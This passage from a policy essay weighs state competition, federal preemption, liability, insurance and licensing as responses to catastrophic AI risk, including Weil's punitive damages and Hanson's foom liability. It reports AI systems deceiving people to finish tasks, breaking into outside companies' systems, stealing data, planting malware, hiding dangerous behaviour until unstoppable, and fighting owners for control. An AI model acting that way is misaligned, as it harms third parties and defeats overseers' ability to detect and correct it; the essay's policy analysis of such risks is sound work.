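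Kahan's *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (2023) reviews the evidence and finds it almost necessarily inconclusive. Share prices typically rise by about 1 percent when a company announces that it will reincorporate in another state. That supports Winter and Romano, but shareholders have to approve such a move, so managers may propose only the ones that shareholders will tolerate. Two studies found that companies were more likely to stay in their home state if it had laws protecting managers from hostile takeovers, which supports Cary. A later study found the opposite. Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns compared mergers that moved companies' assets into and out of Delaware and found that Delaware law neither added nor subtracted value (*The Delaware Delusion*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015).

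Kahan also doubts that most states compete at all. He and Ehud Kamar argued that only Delaware actively sought incorporations, because other states stood to earn little from them. Nevada became a partial exception. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax, an annual charge on companies incorporated there, from $85 to $11,100, and it attracted some companies that wanted very lax law. A Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a controlling owner. The threat of further departures plainly influenced that change, but people still dispute whether it made the law worse.

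Even if Winter and Romano were clearly right about corporate law, that would be little evidence about how competition among states would handle AI catastrophes. Their argument depends on shareholders, who lose money under bad corporate law but can vote against a move to another state or pay less for the shares. Third parties harmed by an AI model can do neither.

### When the strictest rule spreads

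Competition can also make rules stricter. California began regulating car exhaust in the 1960s, and Congress let it keep stricter limits than the rest of the country. Other states copied them, and carmakers found it costly to build different cars for different states. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995. Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide.

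Suppose following one state's strict rule everywhere would cost a developer $30 million a year. Following it only in that state would cost $10 million, plus $50 million to maintain a separate version of the product. The developer would follow the rule everywhere, because $30 million is less than $60 million. If a separate version cost only $5 million, the developer would follow the rule only in that state, at a total cost of $15 million. If customers there brought in less than that, it would stop selling in the state.

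A strict rule spreads when the market is too valuable to leave and the product is hard to vary by market. Rules about training and planning should spread easily, because a developer trains a frontier model once and a plan for controlling dangerous abilities normally covers the whole company. Rules about how a finished product behaves are easier to confine, because a company can switch off a feature only for European users.

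### The frontier laws of 2026

California enacted the first of three similar state laws in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York followed in December. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described the signing as part of a push for a national framework led by the states.

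According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

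Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to a national standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) likewise calls them essentially a national framework. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. For frontier safety, "national standard" fits better. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. "Patchwork" better describes the many other state laws on chatbots, hiring software and training data.

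The audits also fit the two-state example. According to MeriTalk SLG, the Illinois bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so legislators risked few jobs. California, where most of them are based, has not required audits. But three laws are too few to prove a pattern, and California did act first.

Utah has tried relaxing rules instead. Since 2024 it has run a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test a product under supervision with temporary relief from state rules or penalties. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic's software renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. This comes close to meeting Tiebout's conditions, because most of the patients who benefit from the software or suffer from its mistakes live in Utah. Other states can wait for the results. But the effects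 of a sandbox for testing whether a model can design a virus would not be confined to one state.

The European Union's AI Act covers much of the same ground as the three state laws. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The EU has moved to postpone its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, but this does little to ease frontier developers' safety duties.

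### What developers have done

No leading developer appears to have left California because of its frontier law. Leaving would achieve little, since New York's law, for example, covers models that developers deploy in the state, wherever they trained them. AI developers cannot choose their safety law as easily as companies choose their corporate law.

Threats to leave may still have weakened California's rules before any company moved. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed the milder law.

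In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in Europe, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Meta's main difficulty was privacy law and Apple's was competition law, so neither case shows that safety rules drive companies away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds it.

The leading developers' safety plans generally apply to a model wherever they offer it. This is weak evidence that one jurisdiction's strict rule has spread to others, because several developers had published such plans before any law required them. The laws made the plans harder to abandon, but there is not yet evidence that one state or the EU can force developers everywhere to take a burdensome precaution they would otherwise reject.

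Developers would still prefer a single rule. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", and that the company's president helps fund a political group that wants Congress to override state AI laws.

### The fight over preemption

Congress has so far refused to block states from enforcing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states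 with laws the administration considered burdensome.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can displace one, but that takes an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The order can still deter states that depend on the money or do not want to pay for a lawsuit.

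The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. A document from Trahan's office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized", meaning that Congress would adopt similar standards and state attorneys general could enforce them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

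The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is narrower, but its preemption has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and verification, or report incidents. States could keep general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for children and conditions on what their own agencies buy. A court might read "new" to spare the existing frontier laws, but the bill bars states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, so its sponsors probably meant to displace the overlapping parts of those laws. Ordinary injury suits and California's voluntary system for designating verifiers would survive.

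The bill's ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds an AI model, but its annual audits would apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company that trained a dangerous model for $300 million might owe no federal audit, and no state could require one. As training becomes cheaper, more companies could go unaudited. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so extending the audits to these companies would take another act of Congress.

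Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want heavy regulation but notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch. The obvious compromise is stronger federal rules in return for preemption of state laws, but the sides have not yet reached one, and state laws stand until Congress acts. A Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption on December 2, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

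### Laboratories and tollbooths

Libertarians disagree about state experiments. Those who favor them distrust a single rule from Washington for the same reasons that they distrust a single licensor. One state can try a regulatory sandbox while another tries liability. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that federalism offers hope of getting unpopular data centers built, and that states are unlikely to overrule local opposition. Data centers suit this approach because the noise and much of the tax revenue stay nearby.

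Supporters of a single market worry that each state will impose costs on companies elsewhere. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem", after the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. Suppose a testing rule would cost developers in state A $20 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm, half of it in each state. State B, which has no developers, gains $5 million by imposing the rule on every model its residents use, but the two states together lose $10 million. Competition can thus make rules too strict in states with no developers, as well as too lax in states that have developers to lose.

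A federal minimum would stop states from attracting developers with dangerously weak rules, but states could still add their own requirements. A federal maximum would prevent those added burdens, but it would also stop states from correcting a rule that turned out to be too weak. For frontier safety, a minimum is more urgent than a maximum because the three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them still adds little burden. The case for a maximum would become much stronger if states began to demand conflicting tests of the same model.

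## Why courts and insurers cannot price the largest losses

Even if every state adopted the same liability rule and insurance requirement, developers would still do too little to prevent the largest disasters, because a court cannot collect more than a developer has and an insurer will not promise more than it can pay. The insurer also needs some idea of how likely the disaster is, and the court must still be functioning afterward.

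### Limited assets

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year (0.1% × $1 trillion). But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year (0.1% × $50 billion). A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would decline it.

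Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the general version. If a company spends *x* on care, an accident that would cause harm *L* has probability *p*(*x*). The socially optimal level of spending minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, but a company with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It therefore takes only the care that would be optimal if the harm equaled its assets.

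In the example, a developer under strict liability would need $400 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Under negligence, where a careful developer owes nothing, it would need only $200 billion. Shavell proved that limited assets generally weaken strict liability more than they weaken negligence. Even a developer that had grown to $400 billion would spend too little under strict liability if the harm were $10 trillion. It would pay no more than $200 million for the precaution, which would be worth up to $5 billion a year to society.

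Market value also overstates what victims could collect. Much of a young company's value comes from expected future profits, and that value would vanish if its model caused a disaster. Shareholders would then lose nearly everything even if no one sued, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them little more reason to be cautious.

Limited assets affect which projects a company takes on, as well as how carefully it runs them. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose the AI model above earns $300 million a year and has no other benefits. Society would be better off without it, because even with the precaution, which costs $200 million, the model would cause $500 million of expected harm. But the developer skips the precaution, expects to pay $50 million in damages and keeps $250 million.

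Such a developer has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the $1 trillion harm would cost at least $1 billion a year, and 95 percent of that premium would pay for losses the developer could otherwise leave to its victims. A law could require the cover, but an insurer would still have to be willing to sell it.

Higher damages would not help either. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes defendants who cannot pay from those who are never caught, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. Multiplying damages helps when developers escape some claims, but raising an award from $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion has no effect on a developer that could not pay the smaller amount.

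Some developers may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout calls this expectation "charity hazard", and it further reduces the loss a developer expects to bear. The government cannot easily prevent it by promising not to intervene, because few people would believe it would let a critical industry fail or leave disaster victims without help.

### Claims that arrive together

An insurer can cope with large claims if they come from many clients at different times. Suppose it sells 100 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay 100 × 1% × $10 million = $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million, or about $10 million. A $40 million fund would cover a year's claims more than 99 percent of the time.

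Now suppose that all 100 clients use the same AI model, and a single fault would make them all claim at once. The insurer still owes $10 million a year on average, but it owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation rises to about $100 million, and in the year of the claims the $40 million fund would pay victims only 4% of what they are owed.

Correlation also makes the policies more expensive, because the insurer has to hold more capital and investors want a return on it. If they want 5 percent a year, the insurer has to earn $2 million on the $40 million fund it needs when claims are independent, but $50 million on the $1 billion fund it needs when all its clients could fail together. Average claims are about $10 million a year in both cases, so before overheads it would have to charge its clients a total of about $12 million a year in the first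 case and $60 million in the second.

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation of total claims is only a tenth of the expected total. But if all 10,000 policies depend on the same model, they could cost the insurer $100 billion in one year.

AI risks are more correlated than most insured risks. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could reach thousands of policyholders. In 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model, made it flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later, but it had already reached customers with nothing else in common. Claims can also rise together when no model is faulty. A new model that is good at finding software flaws makes everyone's computers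 easier to attack, and a single appeals court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for the same practice.

Real portfolios fall between the two extremes. Trout and colleagues point out that each supplier maintains several families of models, that most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another supplier, and that developers fix flaws quickly. In the example, dividing the 100 clients equally among four models that failed independently would halve the standard deviation to about $50 million, which is still five times the figure for independent claims.

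AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, so a disaster that destroyed confidence in them could also reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived. For now, insurers often exclude large outages at the companies that supply AI models, so businesses lack cover for failures that would hit many of them at once.

Frontier developers themselves are even harder to insure. There are so few of them that an insurer could not cover one disaster with premiums from many safe clients, even if the developers' risks were unrelated.

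### Losses too rare to measure

Insurers usually estimate the chance of a loss by counting past losses. This does not work for rare disasters. To rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, an insurer would need about 3,000 years without a disaster, during which the risk stayed the same.

Engineering knowledge can partly replace experience. Trout and colleagues note that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating accidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, and credit much of this to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. But reactors changed slowly, and engineers knew how a pump or valve could fail. Nobody has a comparable account of how, or how often, an AI model might come to deceive its developer.

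Everyday AI incidents are a poor guide to the worst ones. In an index by Trout and colleagues, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 percent, though the underlying data are noisy. Meanwhile, the largest claims grew from the few hundred dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to tens of millions. A Minnesota solar company has sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly lost the solar company contracts worth that much.

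How much this matters depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the probabilities of the largest losses. The tail is fat if these probabilities fall slowly as losses grow. The table compares two possible worlds, in both of which a $1 billion loss has a 1 percent chance each year. A loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer in world A but only ten times rarer in world B.

| Size of loss | Yearly chance in A | Expected yearly loss in A | Yearly chance in B | Expected yearly loss in B |
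|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | $100,000 | 0.01% | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001% | $10,000 | 0.001% | $10 million |

The expected loss is about $11 million a year in world A and $40 million in world B. If the table were extended to larger losses, the total for A would hardly change, while the total for B would grow by $10 million with each added row. An insurer that paid at most $1 billion per disaster would cover 91 percent of the expected loss in A but only 28 percent in B, so its premium in B would leave out most of the expected loss.

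The insurer would not soon learn from experience which world it was in. Even in world B, the chance of no loss above $1 billion in 50 years is about 95 percent, and until such a loss occurred, the loss records in the two worlds would look much the same.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that uncertainty about the structure of a risk fattens the tail of any forecast, even if the forecaster learns correctly from new evidence. Suppose that yearly changes in people's consumption follow a bell curve, but economists have to estimate its width from limited data. The true curve may be wider than their estimate, so forecasters have to give extreme outcomes more weight than the best-fitting curve does.

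Weitzman's "dismal theorem" also assumes that the value of an extra dollar to people rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Suppose that value rises 100-fold with each tenfold fall in consumption. Let the chance of consumption falling to a tenth of today's level be 1 in 1,000, to a hundredth 1 in 10,000, and to a thousandth 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each chance by the corresponding value of an extra dollar, relative to today, gives 0.1, 1 and 10. If the pattern continues, each worse outcome is ten times less likely but adds ten times as much to the sum, so the sum has no limit.

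Under these conditions, if prior knowledge does not rule out the worst outcomes, society's expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. The theorem shows that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on the worst loss the analyst chooses to include, and past data cannot settle that choice. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely, or that people should spend everything they have on preventing one.

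In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. The theorem's assumption about welfare is easy to doubt, because people accept small risks of death to save time or money and so do not treat avoiding ruin as infinitely valuable. With any cap on the worst loss, the expected loss is finite.

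Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). It is reasonable to apply the theorem to AI with the same emphasis. A ceiling on losses makes the expected loss finite, but if that ceiling is human extinction, the expected loss is still enormous and still depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

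### When nobody can pay or collect

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. They expect limited cover for disasters below $50 billion, such as one comparable to the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers worldwide in 2024. They expect virtually no private cover for "societal-scale" risks above that figure, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or a loss of control over advanced systems. The $1 trillion disaster in the example is 20 times the $50 billion threshold. COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $20 trillion.

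Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer individual businesses policies worth billions by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data and study correlated failures together. Even then, Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover for societal-scale risks.

Direct damage may be only a small part of the cost. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed about $42 billion of property in today's money, but Trout and colleagues put the total loss at around $150 billion, mostly because frightened people changed their behavior. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and kept airliners on the ground until governments stepped in. In their worst case, an AI disaster that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output. Courts would award little of that, because most of it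 would be purely financial loss.

Suppose a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost Americans $10 trillion. If the developer had $50 billion in assets and a court seized all of it, victims would receive half a cent per dollar lost, or about $150 per American. The court would first have to trace the outbreak to the model, and victims in other countries would be competing for the same money. Tran argues that no single state could remedy the worst AI harms.

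Human extinction would leave no claimants and no courts, so a developer's expected liability for it would be zero however rich the developer was, and an insurance policy would never pay out. The developer's leaders would lose their own lives too, which is a stronger deterrent than any damages. But each leader would be risking billions of other lives along with their own, and people do accept small risks of death for a large enough reward. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring smaller harms might still help control the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have the same causes.

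### What a licensor can do better

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. He suggested that society's choices between the two are broadly sensible, with courts handling most ordinary accidents and governments directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

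Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to fit the average. The safest companies then take more care than they should, and the most dangerous ones take less. An AI developer likewise knows its model better than an official does. Its advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because it has never seen one either, and the government may have classified weapons information that the developer lacks.

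A company's inability to pay for the harm it causes and its chance of escaping a suit are both reasons to prefer regulation to liability. In the same model, a company takes care as if the harm were *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a suit, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. If the developer in the example, with its $50 billion in assets, had an even chance of escaping a suit, it would take only as much care as if a $1 trillion disaster would cost $25 billion. A rule that requires the precaution works even if the developer could never pay for the disaster.

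When accidents are rare, lawsuits cost less to run than a licensing agency, because an agency needs staff every year and lawsuits cost little until someone is hurt. That saving is small compared with the losses at stake. If an agency costing $100 million a year made the developer adopt its $200 million precaution, society would still gain $200 million a year on average.

Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is usually best. The threat of a lawsuit makes many companies do more than the rules require, which lets the regulator set a lower minimum and burden safe companies less. But liability adds nothing if companies' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough. On this reasoning, liability and regulation should both help prevent AI accidents that cost a few billion dollars, but preventing one that costs trillions depends almost entirely on regulation.

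This is an argument for regulation in general, but an ordinary safety rule may not be enough. Shavell pointed out that under safety rules, as under negligence, companies that comply may still take on too many risky projects. If the law merely required the precaution in the example, the developer would spend $200 million on it, expect to pay $25 million in damages and keep $75 million of its $300 million in earnings. It would therefore keep running the model unless a licensor refused permission, even though the model's costs to society, including expected harm, exceed its benefits by $400 million a year.

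The licensor does not know the probabilities either. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year, and experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected harm is between $100 million and $10 billion a year. Refusing permission costs society $900 million a year if the low estimate is right, and granting it costs $9 billion a year if the high estimate is right. If those were the only two possibilities, the licensor should refuse unless it was more than about 91 percent sure of the low estimate.

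A licensor can also delay a release while testers try to narrow the range, but if they learn nothing, the delay only postpones the benefits. Or it can cap the number of users, as the government did when it limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. A cap can reduce the possible damage even if nobody knows how likely that damage is, as long as the developer keeps control of the model.

Libertarians reply that an official works from the same poor evidence as everyone else and loses nothing by being wrong. Being 91 percent sure is also a judgment nobody can check. An official who fears blame may refuse too often, because the public notices disasters but not the cures missed when a model is delayed. An official under pressure from the president or the industry may approve too often. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, similarly treat both courts and regulators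 as prone to misjudging precautions, so the best mix depends on how competent each is.

The libertarians are right that the licensor has no special insight, but the developer and its insurer do not bear most of the loss either. The developer in the example would keep all of its profits and pay for only 5 percent of the disaster, so it has a consistent reason to release the model, whereas an official could err toward approval or refusal. A refusal is also usually easier to reverse than a release, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights.

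That last advantage is weakest for models that help defenders. The browser maker Mozilla, using Anthropic's Mythos, issued 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If a licensor had kept Mythos from Mozilla, many of the flaws Mozilla fixed would have been left for attackers to find.

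## Ways to extend liability and insurance to catastrophe

Some proposals would charge developers that could never pay for a catastrophe a smaller amount beforehand, either after a lesser accident that reveals the danger or before any accident. The United States already takes a different approach to nuclear power and terrorism, spreading the largest losses across an industry and the government.

### Punitive damages for near misses

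Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants insurers to verify frontier developers, also proposes extra damages when a model does an ordinary amount of harm in a way that could have gone much worse. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a model that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The model cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some of them, and they fall ill and sue. A court can compensate these patients, but Weil would add damages because the developer released a model that would deceive people to finish a task and could not have been sure that the harm would stop there.

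Suppose a model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 percent chance of producing a warning case first. For the developer to expect to pay $1 billion, the award in the warning case must be

(0.01% × $10 trillion) ÷ 1% = $100 billion,

on top of the victims' compensation. A precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe would halve the award, so the developer would gain by spending up to $500 million on it.

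One model can injure many people, and some injuries reveal more about the catastrophic risk than others. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate, *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own damages, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all compensable harm expected from the model. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of *E*<sub>P</sub> over all compensable injuries. Suppose half of a model's compensable harm comes from agents that break into computers and half from bad medical advice. If *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1 for the break-ins and 0.2 for the advice, the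 average is 0.6. The formula then assigns about $833 million of a $1 billion *N* to the break-ins and $167 million to the advice, so the developer has the most reason to contain its agents.

Weil is not quite consistent about dividing by the chance of a warning case. His definition of *C*<sub>T</sub> as expected harm already includes the division, but he also suggests measuring *C*<sub>T</sub> by the harm the model has actually done. In his example, a developer that created a one-in-a-million risk of extinction pays one-millionth of the value of humanity, with no division. Omitting the division gives the right incentive only if a warning case is certain. If its chance is 1 percent, the developer expects to pay only $10 million for a $1 billion risk.

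The division may push the award above what the developer can pay. A developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to lose 1% × $50 billion = $500 million from an award in a warning case, half of what it would expect to lose if it could pay the full $100 billion. That is still 100 times the $5 million it would expect to lose if it paid only after the catastrophe itself. However, the limit on what it can pay distorts its choices. The developer would save nothing by halving the chance of catastrophe, because the award would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion and still take everything it had. Halving the chance of a warning case would save it $250 million, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely.

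Weil would reduce this problem with compulsory insurance. However, in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said current policies cover at most around $10 billion. Some states, including California and New York, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages.

### Whether a court could set the award

A jury would have to estimate *N* as it stood when the developer trained or released the model, without hindsight. Weil suggests that technical evaluators list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing one that way and the chance that a capable model would do so. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum, since the evaluators might have missed some of the ways.

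Each side would bring its own experts. If the plaintiff's expert put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the defendant's put it at 1 in 10 million, the award would be $100 billion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second. Weil told Filan that juries do not have to be accurate, as long as they do not err systematically in one direction. That would be enough if the company could pay every award, but the errors do not cancel out when the largest awards exceed its assets.

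In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that every program to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how big the risk is. This is true, but some programs need a more precise estimate than others. A licensor that refuses any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would refuse a model whether its chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but the punitive award would be ten times larger at 1 in 1,000.

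Existing law is a bigger obstacle than calculating the damages. A near miss may not involve the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require, and American courts have no precedent for basing an award on harm that never happened. If the victims lost $5 million, the Supreme Court's tenfold guideline would also limit the award to about $50 million, less than even the defendant's expert proposed.

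Weil does not expect courts to change these rules on their own. He told Filan that legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that a statute might partly address the constitutional objection by giving developers fair notice. Congress or a state would therefore have to act before the first case, and judges might still strike down the award.

### Missing and hidden warnings

The proposal works only for types of catastrophe that could also occur on a smaller scale. A model that deceives clumsily will get caught and somebody can sue, but a more capable one might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Weil's proposal requires only a high chance that each dangerous model would produce a warning case, and in principle the threat of a damages award could make developers careful enough that no case arises. But in a comment on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in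 Mitigating AI Risk*, he conceded that the framework would not work very well if developers expected warnings to be rare. He also worries that developers might train away small, embarrassing failures without removing the larger danger.

The incidents of 2026 suggest what a warning case might look like. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models they were testing had entered outside companies' systems. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models took data from one company and planted malware at another. The affected companies could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, though the usual limits on claims for financial loss might exclude some of it. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, in addition to the states' consumer protection suits.

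Weil's formula would give an uncertain result here. A plaintiff could argue that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the break-ins and would also make a loss of control less likely, which suggests a high *E*<sub>P</sub>. Anthropic could answer that a contractor had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet, so the incident revealed more about the contractor's setup than about the model. Neither argument helps much in estimating the chance that the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

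The clearest change afterwards was in disclosure. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, where it found intrusions that nobody had noticed for months. The White House then ordered developers to report known incidents. Freedman, who runs the verification nonprofit Fathom, and Hadfield object that the public learned of the first cases only because the companies chose to reveal them. The threat of a $100 billion award would have made disclosure much less attractive and given Anthropic a reason not to search its old records.

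The law would have to require developers to report near misses, and fines alone could not enforce that. If a developer had a 20 percent chance of being caught concealing a near miss, the fine would have to exceed five times the award, or $500 billion in the example, which no developer could pay. Enforcement would need inspectors with access to the records, protection for whistleblowers, or criminal penalties for executives, and each of these requires a government.

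### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a similar charge that avoids estimating the chance of catastrophe. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change, and its owners notice nothing until they can no longer control it. Hanson thinks this less likely than many others do. His post *Foom Liability* argues that such a specific disaster should have many near misses for each full occurrence, so penalties that rise with the closeness of the miss would discourage the disaster too. He would make the developer strictly liable for

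*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>.

*H* is the victims' harm, *M* is a fixed minimum and *F* is a multiplier above 1. *N* here is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

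With *M* at $10 million, *F* at 3 and harm of $5 million, a developer would owe $15 million × 3<sup>4</sup> = $1.2 billion for an accident that met four conditions, and about $98 billion for one that met all eight. Hanson wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real without imposing much of a burden if it was not. A developer whose systems never come close to foom pays only modest damages, however likely people think foom is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, said that if governments enforced the policy worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

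According to Weil, Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and the formula weights them equally for no clear reason. In the 2026 break-ins, for example, the models were acting as agents, could do a wide range of tasks and in one case took another company's data, so three conditions were met. If a jury also found that the owner had monitored them negligently, the damages would triple from $405 million to $1.2 billion. Still, disagreements about eight conditions are narrower than disagreements about the probability of catastrophe, which could change Weil's award a thousandfold.

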